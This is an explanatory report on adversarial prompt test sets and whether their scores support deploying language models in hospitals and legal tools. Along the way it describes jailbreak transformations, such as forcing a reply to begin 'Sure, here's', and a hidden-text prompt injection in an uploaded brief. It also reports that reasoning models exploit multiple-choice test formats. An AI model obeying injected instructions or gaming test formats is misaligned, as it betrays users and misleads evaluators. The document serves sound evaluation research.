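# Adversarial Prompt Test Sets as Evidence for Deploying Language Models in Medicine and Law

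## What adversarial prompt test sets are and what they are used to show

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A prompt is the text it takes in, which may be a question, an instruction, a pasted document or a mixture of these. A test set is a list of prompts with a way to tell good answers from bad ones. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody wrote or altered to make a model fail, which can mean giving a wrong answer, an unsafe answer, or different answers to two versions of the same question. A perturbation is a change to an existing prompt, such as a misspelling or an extra sentence.

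Adversarial prompts often involve no attacker. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines the older term "adversarial example" as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, without mentioning motive. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies "adversarial prompt" to typos and synonyms of the kind that ordinary users type by accident, and acknowledges that this stretches the term. A good score on an adversarial test set may therefore mean that a model withstands deliberate attacks, or only that it copes with typos. People use "robustness" for both, and for several other properties.

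Developers run these tests to find weaknesses, but other people use the scores to help decide whether to buy or install a system. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 request for comments on a draft guide to automated testing, NIST expected better test practice to inform these decisions and invited procurement specialists and business decision-makers to respond. NIST also acknowledged that such tests cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. A hospital or law firm choosing a product may have little other evidence.

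### Two example products

Two imaginary products illustrate the choice. The first is a hospital assistant. A patient asks whether she should take her usual tablets on the morning of a scan. The assistant reads her message and part of her record and drafts a reply. A clinician checks the draft, corrects or replaces it if needed, and sends the answer.

The other is a legal research tool. It answers questions asked in everyday language by stating the law and citing cases and statutes. Lawyers use it, and so do people without a lawyer, such as a tenant facing eviction. A lawyer who doubts a citation knows where to look it up, but the tenant may not know that citations can be wrong.

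### The main families of adversarial prompt

The simplest adversarial prompts reword a question without changing its meaning. For example, "Should I take my tablets before the scan?" might be misspelled as "shud i take my tablts before the scan" or paraphrased as "Scan tomorrow. Tablets first or wait?" The correct answer is the same for all three versions, so a model fails the test if its advice changes.

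Other prompts contain a falsehood. For example, a user asks the legal tool which article of the US Constitution sets the prime minister's term of office. The tool should point out that the United States has no prime minister instead of picking an article and explaining it. A misleading premise is less blatant. The patient might add that her neighbour is quite sure tablets never matter before scans, and the tester checks whether the neighbour's confidence changes the draft.

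Other test prompts make requests that a model should refuse. A mild example asks the hospital assistant for a sick note covering a day that the patient spent at the beach. Testers often disguise such requests, a practice known as jailbreaking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tester starts with a plain harmful request and transforms it, for instance by translating it into a computer encoding or adding an order to begin the reply with "Sure, here's". MedSafetyBench is a medical test set of requests that a model should refuse. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the specialist tests of misuse, ethical compliance and resistance to jailbreaks.

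Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a lawyer uploads the other side's brief for a summary, and the brief contains an instruction in white type to ignore the brief and supply a pancake recipe. If the tool returns a recipe, the injection worked, even though the lawyer did nothing unusual and may never see the instruction. NIST calls an attack by the system's own user "direct" prompt injection. The OECD's summary of NIST's taxonomy also lists indirect injection, which includes the example above.

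All of these fit on a fixed list that can be given to any model. In adaptive testing, each new prompt depends on the model's last answer, so the prompts can't all be listed in advance. For example, a tester asks how many days February has in a leap year. The model answers 29, and the tester objects that the hospital's calendar shows 28. If the model stands by its answer, the tester claims to have printed the calendar; if it expresses doubt, the tester presses it on that doubt. A second model that answered differently would get different messages from the second turn onwards, so the two models would not have taken the same test.

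Red teaming is the general term for deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. In a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, NAAIMES (2026) describes it as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities and notes that testers can automate some of it, including refusal testing.

### How a set is built and scored

PromptRobust is now a historical example, but it shows the procedure well. Zhu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and several universities started from 13 public datasets covering 8 tasks, including sentiment analysis, grammar checking, translation and mathematics. None of the tasks resembles answering a patient's question or researching a point of law. Each input combined an instruction with a sample, such as a sentence to classify. The team altered only the instruction. Each instruction is used with hundreds of samples,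 so altering one can spoil hundreds of answers.

They altered instructions at four levels, using seven methods. Each example starts from an instruction to act as a mathematics instructor and "calculate the answer" to a problem. The last column gives the average relative loss of performance across models and datasets for each method at that level.

| Level | What changes | Example | Average loss |
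|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Typing errors inside words | "calculate the answex" | 17% and 21% |
| Word | Substitutes that software rates as similar | "calculate the sum"; "calculate the address" | 31% and 33% |
| Sentence | Irrelevant text at the end | "and false is not true" | 11% and 12% |
| Semantic | Wording that has passed through another language and back into English | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

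(The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level changes. Its results section gives 33%, which agrees with its own detailed figures.)

Software chose the typing errors and substitute words by trying one variant after another and looking for those that lowered the model's performance most, within limits on how far the wording could change. One method allowed at most 30 single-character edits. Producing one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through a dataset on average, so the team used samples of the larger datasets. Because the software could produce wording such as "Calculate the address", the team also asked five people to compare altered instructions with the originals, and reports that the five found at least 85% acceptable.

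The figure of 4,788 adversarial prompts counts instructions altered against five separate models, not questions that every model answered. For each dataset and each model, the team took three instructions of each of four types and altered each one with seven methods, which makes 84 altered instructions. On a sentiment dataset with 872 sentences, that meant 73,248 answers to score for a single model. Thirteen datasets and five models give 5,460 altered instructions. Two of the models produced meaningless output on four of the datasets, and leaving those out removes 672, which brings the total to 4,788. (The subtraction printed in the paper's footnote comes to 3,444.) GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was too expensive to attack directly, so the team gave it the prompts they had made to defeat ChatGPT.

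A product document that cites "PromptBench" could mean either PromptRobust, which first appeared under that name, or the larger software library that grew out of it and kept the name. *PromptBench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the library as covering 12 tasks and 22 datasets, with the same seven attack methods as PromptRobust built in.

### Two ways of reporting the result

Zhu and colleagues report a performance drop rate:

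performance drop rate = 1 − (total score with the altered prompt ÷ total score with the original prompt)

Both totals cover the same samples. For classification tasks the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; translation and reading comprehension use graded scores. Suppose the legal tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right with the original instruction and 600 right with a misspelt one. The drop rate is 1 − 600/800, or 0.25. A much worse tool that falls from 400 right to 300 has the same drop rate, so the figure does not measure how good the tool was to begin with. Gains and losses also cancel. If a typo turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the drop rate is zero, though 100 users would have got a different answer. The drop rate can also be negative. GPT-4 scored −0.03 on one dataset, meaning it did slightly better with the damaged instructions.

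The average drop rate across all methods and datasets was 0.08 for GPT-4 and Google's Flan-UL2, 0.18 for ChatGPT, and 0.69 for Vicuna, a small open model. Later models have superseded all of these, so the numbers don't show how any product on sale today would perform, but the methods have stayed in use longer. Zheng and colleagues applied PromptRobust's changes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open models, all now superseded, using biomedical questions among other material.

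Zheng and colleagues report an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of samples. An attack succeeds if it produces the failure under test, which depends on the task. On biomedical questions, the failure is an output that no longer contains the correct answer. On translation, it is an output that scores below 20 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. For computer code, they use another language model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

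The failure rate that testers report depends on which wrong answers they count and which total they use as the denominator. If the misspelling in the legal tool's test only ever turned right answers wrong, and did so 200 times, it changed 20% of all 1,000 answers, or 25% of the 800 that were right without it. A tester who counts every wrong answer to a misspelt prompt, including the 200 that were wrong anyway, would report 40%.

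For requests that a model should refuse, success means that the model complied. The number of attempts matters because most models vary their answers from one run to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of working on any one try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). They chose 392 because a published comparison had allowed one jailbreaking method that many responses per request and its rival only one. The researchers who ran it reported success rates of 89% and 31% and concluded that the first method was more effective. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with what counted as success, who or what decided, and how many tries each request got.

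### From a good score to a decision to deploy

Suppose the maker of the hospital assistant reports acceptable drafts on 970 of 1,000 adversarial prompts and concludes that the hospital can deploy it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a benchmark score, which summarises behaviour on selected tasks under some scoring procedure, from reliability, which concerns the chance of failure in future use under stated conditions. The maker therefore has to connect the score to reliability, and a decision to deploy also has to take account of harm. The maker's full argument has six premises.

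1. **The items are fair and correctly scored.** Each altered prompt still has the answer that the answer key gives it, and the scorer (the person, rule or model that decides what counts as a failure) decides correctly. Only then were there really 970 acceptable drafts.

2. **The test prompts have a known relation to prompts in use.** Patients send some kinds of message every hour and others once a year. The test need not copy that mixture, but somebody must be able to get from the failure rate on the test to the failure rate in use.

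3. **There are enough independent tests.** A thousand prompts might be a thousand different questions, or fifty questions in twenty wordings each. The argument needs enough separate evidence to support a claim as strong as the one the maker is making.

4. **Resistance carries over to prompts that are not on the list.** Patients will find wordings that no tester thought of, and anyone who wants the assistant to misbehave will go looking for them.

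5. **The model's errors track harm once people and other software are involved.** The test scored drafts, and patients receive replies. Between the two stand a clinician who may or may not notice a mistake and a records system that may supply the wrong page. The legal tool needs this premise twice over, once for lawyers and once for people without one, since the same wrong answer meets different checks.

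6. **The remaining risk is acceptable.** The assistant failed on 30 prompts. Someone has to judge whether the harm that such failures would cause is tolerable, given what the hospital gains and what happens to patients' messages now.

If all six premises hold, the score gives the hospital a reason to deploy. Support for one premise cannot make up for a lack of support for another. For example, testing ten thousand more prompts of the same sort would not show whether clinicians catch bad drafts. If a premise is false, the assistant is not necessarily dangerous, but the hospital would need some other reason to think it safe.

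## What robustness means and when a changed prompt is a fair test

Whether a test item is fair depends on which kind of robustness it tests. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 kinds, from resistance to attacks to steady performance as a disease becomes more or less common. Of the more than 50 biomedical AI models it covers, about 31% had no robustness test. The most common evidence, offered for a third of the models, was consistent performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence because it is generally not known how the datasets relate to one another.

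### Five properties with one name

When people call a language model robust, they usually mean one of five things. The table lists each meaning with a test of the hospital assistant.

| Property | What the tester does | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Sends the same message ten times | Give the same advice each time |
| Stability | Misspells or paraphrases the message | Give the same advice |
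| Sensitivity | Changes "scan" to "operation" | Give the advice for an operation |
| Resistance to misleading content | Adds the neighbour's confident opinion | Disregard the neighbour |
| Refusal | Asks for a sick note for the day at the beach | Decline |

An assistant that answered every message with "Please contact your care team" would pass four of these tests. Its answer never varies, typos don't affect it, the neighbour can't sway it, and it never writes a sick note. It would score 100% on a test set made up only of harmful requests. But it would fail the sensitivity test, and it would be useless because it couldn't answer even an ordinary question about tablets. A refusal rate on harmful requests therefore means little without the refusal rate on reasonable ones.

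Less extreme models have gaps too. An assistant might handle any misspelling and still be swayed by the neighbour. An assistant that discounted everything patients say would not be swayed, but it would also ignore a patient who correctly points out that her record lists a drug she stopped taking last year.

Testers can easily mistake poor repeatability for poor stability. Suppose the legal tool gets one answer in ten wrong at random, whatever the wording. If a tester sends each question once in plain English and once with typos, one answer will be right and the other wrong in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester may blame the typos, but sending the plain version twice would have produced the same 18%.

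Xian and colleagues recommend writing a specification for each task before testing. Their example is a pharmacy chatbot for over-the-counter medicines. The chatbot has to handle typos and paraphrases, may decline to help if the patient won't give enough information, and must decline requests for prescription drugs. With this specification, a tester can tell whether refusing a given prompt is a success or a failure.

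### Average-case and worst-case scores

Suppose a tester writes 100 legal questions in ten wordings each, and the tool gets 950 of the 1,000 answers right. Its average-case accuracy is 95%. The tester could also count a question as passed only if the tool gets all ten wordings right, which gives a worst-case accuracy. That figure depends on where the 50 errors fall:

- If the tool gets five questions wrong in every wording, the other 95 questions pass and worst-case accuracy is 95%.
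- If 25 questions have two errors each, it is 75%.
- If 50 questions have one error each, it is 50%.

If every answer independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 60 questions would pass (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

"Worst wording" can also mean the style of wording with the lowest score across all the questions. This score can also range from 50% to 95%, but it may differ from the share of questions that pass in all ten styles. If 50 questions have one error each, spread evenly over the ten styles, every style scores 95% although only half of the questions pass in all ten. If all 50 errors occur in the misspelt versions, both figures are 50%, and the developer knows that misspellings are the problem to fix.

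A tenant who asks a question once, in her own words, can expect something closer to the average accuracy, provided that the ten wordings resemble what tenants write. Worst-case accuracy matters more when someone is trying to make the tool misbehave, because that person can keep rewording until it does. Like an attack success rate, worst-case accuracy has to be reported with the number of tries, since adding wordings can lower it but never raise it.

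### Knowing the right answer after the change

A changed prompt is a fair test only if somebody knows the right answer to it. That answer is easy to determine for a misspelled prompt like "shud i take my tablts", but not for some other small changes.

Suppose a patient writes that she takes 5 mg of a drug, and the tester's software changes the dose to 50 mg. This is a one-character edit, like changing "answer" to "answex". But the best reply may now be to query the dose, and an answer key that still lists the original advice would mark that reply wrong. Xian and colleagues object to tests that only limit the number of edits, because the limit doesn't make the altered text realistic. They would give priority to realistic typos and substituted medical terms. But typing 50 for 5 is a realistic typo, so even a realistic change may alter the correct answer.

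Adding material to a prompt raises the same difficulty. If a tester adds to a question about heartburn that the patient's left arm aches, meant as a distraction, a clinician would now want to rule out a heart attack. The tester would therefore be wrong to mark the assistant down as unstable for changing its advice.

Before the test, a qualified person has to sort the altered prompts into those that keep their original answer, those that now have a different known answer, and those that have no single right answer. The last group can still show whether a model asks for missing information, as long as the answer key accepts a question as a correct reply.

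### A legal test with both kinds of change

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, apply this distinction in a test of Chinese criminal law. The model reads the facts of a case and lists the statutory articles that apply. Some changes should not affect the list, such as a different level of court, a
change in the defendant's wealth, a paraphrase or an irrelevant expert opinion. Others should change it, such as replacing intent with negligence or altering the facts so that theft becomes fraud.

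One of their examples adds that a defendant surrendered, which makes Article 67 relevant. A tester who didn't know the article might add the same fact as background detail ("he then walked to the police station and told the officer everything") and mark down every model that changed its answer in response.

If *x* is the original case, *τ(x)* the altered one and *f* the model, then *f(τ(x))* should equal *f(x)* when the change is irrelevant and *y*, the new correct answer, when it is relevant. It isn't enough for the answer to change, since it could change from one wrong list to another. The paper defines "change alignment" inconsistently. The main text defines it as the share of cases in which the answer changed at all, while the appendix defines it as an average score on the cases whose correct answer changed.

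The team built 8,000 pairs of cases for relevant changes and related checks. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 0.74 on change alignment and listed exactly the right articles 69% of the time. For the irrelevant changes, the team appended misleading material to the case, so this part tested resistance to misleading content more than stability under paraphrase. GPT-5.2's list stayed the same in only 6% of these cases.

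These results are weak evidence that GPT-5.2 notices relevant changes far better than it ignores irrelevant ones, because the two halves of the test apparently used cases of very different difficulty. The attack success rate, meaning the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, was 56%. The share of all cases that were right both before and after the attack was 0.8%. If both figures describe the same cases, GPT-5.2 was exactly right on only about 2% of them before the attack (0.0082 ÷ 0.4375), so the 56% was measured on roughly one case in fifty.

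Chen and colleagues also built a system, LexGuard, which combines GPT-5.2 with software that checks legal conditions formally. Its attack success rate was 50%, which is hardly better. But by the same arithmetic, it was right on about 31% of cases before the attacks, and it stayed right on 16% of all cases, compared with 0.8%. A buyer who saw only the attack success rates would miss most of that difference.

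When a prompt combines several edits, a wrong answer doesn't show which one the model mishandled. The example with the surrender, for instance, also adds an intermediary and a corrupt benefit. LexGuard's breakdown of results by type of change covers only about 300 instances, and the correct answer changed in 55% of those labelled "noise", presumably because they also contained other edits.

### The "none of the other answers" study

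The best-known dispute over what a changed prompt measures comes from medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice set based on US medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked the altered questions, the researchers kept 68 in which the new option was correct. Six models were told to reason step by step and answered the original and altered versions of all 68.

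| Model | Right, original form | Right, altered form | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 38 |

(The paper's text assigns the falls for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently from its table. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* agrees with the table. The paper's confidence intervals are omitted here because their bounds are multiples of 1/74, which doesn't fit a test of 68 questions.)

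Bedi and colleagues argue that both forms of a question require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score the same on both, and a lower score on the changed form suggests that it was matching familiar patterns. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) designed the method in *None of the Others* to separate reasoning from memory. Without the familiar answer, a model has to reject every other option.

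Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, a public set of exam questions, and by 50% on a university entrance exam that had never been public. The smaller fall on the private exam is consistent with models remembering some public questions, but memory can't explain a 50% loss on questions they had never seen. The researchers also point out that "none of the others" is common in exams and seldom correct, so models might have learned to avoid it.

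Students also have trouble when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an education study in which average scores fell from 0.61 to 0.42 on such questions. They also trained a small Llama model on questions in this format. Its accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.58 when "none of the above" was correct, but barely changed on standard questions (0.632 to 0.636). This suggests that much of the original loss came from the format and not from missing knowledge. Some of the gain probably came from the model picking "none of the above" more readily, because accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.55 when that option was present but wrong.

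In the Bedi study, the new option was correct in all 68 altered questions, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering. This could mean that they reasoned better or that they were quicker to suspect a trick. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time in a test where it was right 25% of the time, compared with 30% for other models. In their written reasoning, they often treated the question as a trick. However, the same paper describes most reasoning models as rarely choosing that option when a correct one is available, which is hard to reconcile with the 56% figure. Including questions where the new option is wrong would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

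Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, replaced the correct answer in difficult published cases with an option whose wording they varied, leaving three wrong options. GPT-5.2 chose the replacement about half the time when it read "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", and 20% of the time when it read "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues conclude that pattern matching can't fully explain the results and that models avoid answers that give up authority. However, "I don't know" makes a different claim from "None of the Above". A model that is confidently wrong has no reason to say it doesn't know, so the comparison partly measures confidence.

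Some questions are unsuitable for the swap because removing the correct option makes another one defensible. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes defensible because it is the preceding stage. Their rules exclude such questions, and they judged between 50% and 73% of MMLU questions suitable on average, depending on the subject group. Sánchez Salido and colleagues filtered the same benchmark and kept about 95%. Bedi's clinician check left 68 of 100 questions. Guo and colleagues used software to make their substitutions, with up to 1,200 questions per dataset, and describe no clinician check. In cases that ask what to do next, the second-best step may be reasonable once the best one is removed.

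So the study shows that these six models, all now superseded, got many fewer questions right when the expected answer was missing from the list, but it doesn't show why. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* provides better evidence of rigid pattern matching. It compared models with physicians on clinical scenarios designed to trigger a habitual but wrong answer, and the models did worse. Dropping the answer options altogether would test the hospital assistant more directly than either study did, since patients don't supply any.

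### Errors by the scorer

Even a fair question yields a wrong result if the scorer misjudges the answer, sometimes because the answer key is wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions on which all twelve of its models were marked wrong. One depends on a figure that isn't in the dataset. In another, a typo has corrupted the option marked as correct. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, while the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No clinician has ruled on these questions, so the paper calls them candidates for review.

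Rules for comparing an answer with the key can also mark correct answers wrong. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, at first required an exact match, so it marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key had "entire_limb". Its developers converted nine such items to multiple choice and ran them again. Apparent failures on those items fell from 107 to 16, which cut the failure rate for the whole test from 5.5% to about 2.5%. Some of the 91 failures that disappeared may not have been scoring errors, since a list of options also makes a question easier.

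Many testers now use a second language model as the scorer. It reads the question, a reference answer and the tested model's answer, then judges whether the tested model's answer is correct. This method can handle answers such as "the entire limb", but it can be too lenient. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), ten answers contained misspelt medical terms, and the model-based scorers mostly accepted them. Accepting a misspelling is sensible when it is an obvious slip, but dangerous when it turns one drug's name into another's.

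When failures are rare, a few false alarms can swamp them. Suppose the hospital assistant's true failure rate on a test is 1%, so that 10 of 1,000 drafts are bad. The scorer catches all ten but also wrongly flags 3% of the 990 good drafts, which is about 30. The report will give a failure rate of 4%, and three-quarters of the "failures" will be good drafts. In general:

measured rate = (true rate × share of failures caught) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

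A rival assistant with a true failure rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 4.9%. It fails twice as often, but its measured rate is only about a quarter higher. A perfect assistant would have a measured rate of 3%, the same as the 30 failures in 1,000 that the maker reported in the earlier example.

A tester who knows the scorer's error rates can reverse the formula to estimate the true failure rate, but small errors in those rates change the result a lot. With a measured rate of 3.97% and every real failure caught, a false-alarm rate of 3% implies a true failure rate of 1%. The true failure rate would be 1.5% if the false-alarm rate were really 2.5%, and 0.5% if it were 3.5%. Having a clinician reread the 40 flagged drafts would take little time and remove most of the false alarms. The clinician would also have to read a random sample of the other 960 to look for bad drafts that the scorer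 had passed.

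## Finding failures versus estimating how often they occur in use

Suppose clinicians have reread every draft and confirmed that the hospital assistant failed on 30 of 1,000 adversarial prompts. The hospital wants to know what share of drafts will be bad when the assistant replies to the hospital's own patients. That share could be well below 3% if the testers picked unusually difficult prompts, or well above 3% if they left out a kind of message that patients often send and the assistant handles badly.

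### Two purposes of testing

In fault-finding testing, software engineers pick inputs likely to make a program fail, so that they can repair it. In acceptance testing, they run the program on inputs representative of its intended use, to support a claim about the remaining risk. Zhao compares fault-finding testing to driving practice and acceptance testing to a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres the learner finds hardest, so the share that go wrong in a lesson is a poor guide to how the learner will drive to work.

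Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) drew this distinction in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. They use "detection rate" for the probability that a test input triggers a particular failure, and "failure rate" for the probability that an input in normal operation triggers it. They write that the chance of meeting a failure in testing bears "no necessary relation" to the chance of meeting it in use unless testers sample their inputs from expected use.

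Fault-finding is often the quicker way to discover a weakness. Suppose the assistant fails on 40% of messages with a misleading premise, and one patient message in 1,000 contains one. A tester who writes five such messages has a 92% chance of seeing at least one such failure (1 − 0.6⁵), while a tester who draws 1,000 real messages at random has only about a one-in-three chance.

Frankl and colleagues asked which method leaves users with more reliable software after developers repair whatever the tests reveal. When a program has a single weakness, fault-finding does better if it raises the chance of hitting the weakness by a larger factor than it raises the effort each test takes. With several weaknesses it can do worse, because testers may spend their effort on failures that users would almost never meet. The analysis assumes that every repair works and breaks nothing else, which is optimistic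 for a language model because retraining it on one kind of message can change its answers to others.

Some developers using a method called Cleanroom concluded that they could do without fault-finding and relied on careful design and tests drawn from expected use. Frankl and colleagues report that experienced developers of software such as flight controls found this idea profoundly disturbing. Their concern was justified, because if a program already fails very rarely, randomly drawn tests will almost never produce a failure to repair. Fault-finding is then the only kind of testing that offers much hope of improving the program, but it can't show how reliable the program has become.

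### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is an occasion when the program does the wrong thing. One fault may cause failures every day while another causes none in the program's lifetime. In Adams's classic 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running.

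Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause one failure every 5,000 years prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. A developer who reported the 100 repairs would therefore have done less for users than one who reported the single repair.

*Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a commercial system in which the parts with most of the faults found before release had almost no failures in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that engineers may have tested those parts thoroughly and removed the faults, while testing the parts with few known faults less. They couldn't check this because they had no data on testing effort. Similarly, a maker that reports 500 failures from adversarial testing may have a worse model than a maker that reports 50, or may have tested more thoroughly.

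The historical evidence is thin. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny but says it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage. But the arithmetic only requires that some faults cause failures much more often than others, so it doesn't depend on Adams's exact figures.

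Faults are even harder to count in a language model, because there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Frankl and colleagues thought the word "fault" too vague even for ordinary programs, because two programmers can fix the same failure with different changes. They preferred the term "failure region", the set of inputs that a particular repair would fix. The hospital needs to know how many of its patients' messages fall into such regions.

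### The operational profile

An operational profile lists the kinds of input that a system will meet in use, with the frequency of each. It gives the failure rate in use when combined with the probability of failure on each kind:

failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of input of (frequency of that kind × probability of failure on that kind)

Suppose the hospital receives 1,000,000 patient messages a year, of three kinds. The figures below are invented, and a failure is a bad draft, counted before any clinician has seen it.

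| Kind of message | Share of messages | Messages a year | Probability of failure | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 950,000 | 0.2% | 1,900 |
| Garbled or incomplete | 4.9% | 49,000 | 2% | 980 |
| Misleading premise | 0.1% | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.328% | 3,280 |

The assistant is 200 times as likely to fail on a message with a misleading premise as on an ordinary message, yet ordinary messages account for more than half of the failures. Halving the failure probability on ordinary messages would prevent 950 failures a year, while eliminating every failure on misleading premises would prevent only 400.

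Now suppose misleading premises rise to 2% of messages, replacing ordinary ones, perhaps because a false claim about scans and tablets has spread online. Misleading premises now cause 8,000 of about 10,840 failures, or roughly three-quarters. The assistant's failure rate in use has more than tripled, even though the assistant is the same and still fails on 40% of misleading premises.

The formula counts every failure equally. If some failures are much more dangerous than others, the hospital should total the dangerous ones separately. Suppose 1% of the failures on ordinary messages are dangerous, compared with 20% of the failures on misleading premises. In the original table, that makes 19 dangerous failures from ordinary messages and 80 from misleading premises, so misleading premises would become the more urgent problem.

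The same product can fail some users more often than others because they ask different mixes of questions. Suppose the legal research tool fails on 1% of soundly framed questions and 10% of questions that contain a false assumption. If 1% of lawyers' questions contain a false assumption, the tool fails on about 1.1% of their questions. If 20% of tenants' questions do, it fails on 2.8% of theirs. In a real example from Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If those scores carried over to real tasks, a user whose work was nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second could expect about 87% accuracy, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%.

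### Estimating the profile

The hospital could have staff sort a random sample of last year's messages by kind. A sample of 2,000 would probably contain only about two misleading premises, so the estimate for that row would be rough. Last year's messages may also be a poor guide to next year's, since patients may write differently once they know software drafts the replies. Zhao recommends dating each profile, deciding in advance what would trigger an update, and collecting extra examples of rare inputs with serious consequences.

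If the records don't support a single figure, the hospital can use a range. If misleading premises make up between 0.05% and 0.5% of messages, the table gives between about 3,080 and 4,870 failures a year. The hospital can also work backwards from the number of failures it could tolerate. If that number were 5,000 a year, misleading premises would have to make up less than about 0.53% of messages. Staff may find it easier to judge whether the true share is below 0.53% than to estimate it exactly.

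Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, tried the same formula on a toy problem in which a model classified points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated the frequency and failure probability of each. Even here, some cells contained no data, so the team had to use the model's own predictions to guess the right answers there. They also warned that developers usually collect balanced training data, with enough examples of every category, so the data often don't show how common each category is in use. Written questions don't divide into a grid, so the hospital would have to choose its kinds of message by judgement.

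### What a 40% score contributes

A developer who reports only that the assistant failed on 40% of an adversarial set has supplied one entry in the table. The hospital can't treat that figure as the failure rate in use, which was 0.328% in the original example. But once the hospital knows how often patients send such messages, it can use the 40% to estimate how many failures to expect from them, about 400 for each additional thousand.

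This works only if the test's misleading premises resemble those of patients. Suppose half of the test prompts quote a neighbour and the assistant fails on 20% of them, while the other half cite an invented medical guideline and it fails on 60%. The overall failure rate is 40%. If nine out of ten patients with a misleading premise quote a neighbour and the rest cite an invented guideline, the failure probability for these patients is 24% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%), and the table should show 240 failures instead of 400.

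Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one Llama 2 model differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This shows that a model can be extremely sensitive to format, but to estimate its failure rate in use, a tester would also need to know how often users choose each wording and format. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, likewise prefer to measure the proportion of altered inputs that make a model fail, since finding a single one shows only that such inputs exist.

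### Reweighting an adversarial test

Testers can sometimes use one set of tests both to find faults and to estimate the failure rate in use. They deliberately test difficult inputs more often than users send them, then correct for this in the calculation. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. Each result gets a weight:

weight = probability of the input in use ÷ probability of the input in the test

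Suppose a tester draws 1,000 messages at random from each of the hospital's three kinds and sees exactly the expected number of failures.

| Kind of message | Failures in 1,000 tests | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2.85 | 5.70 |
| Garbled or incomplete | 20 | 0.147 | 2.94 |
| Misleading premise | 400 | 0.003 | 1.20 |
| Total | 422 | | 9.84 |

The unweighted failure rate is 422/3,000, or 14%. The weighted rate is 9.84/3,000, or 0.328%, which matches the earlier calculation. The tests also gave the developer 400 failures on misleading premises to study.

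With these weights, one more failure among the ordinary messages would raise the estimate by 950 failures a year, while one more among the misleading premises would raise it by one. An estimate for the whole service can therefore depend heavily on a few results from the part of the test that produced the fewest failures. Zhao recommends checking for such extreme weights.

Reweighting can't make up for kinds of message that are missing from the test. If some patients write in Polish but the test has no Polish messages, there is no result to reweight. The hospital would have to test messages in Polish or exclude them from its claim.

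The method also requires testers to know how likely they were to choose each input, which nobody knows for many adversarial sets. People write prompts they think are tricky, and software like PromptRobust's searches for the most damaging variants. The failure rate on prompts found by such a search depends partly on how long it ran. Grouping the prompts by kind and weighting each kind by how often it occurs in use doesn't solve this, because the prompts within each kind are still the ones that worked best as attacks.

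### Comparing adversarial prompts with real queries

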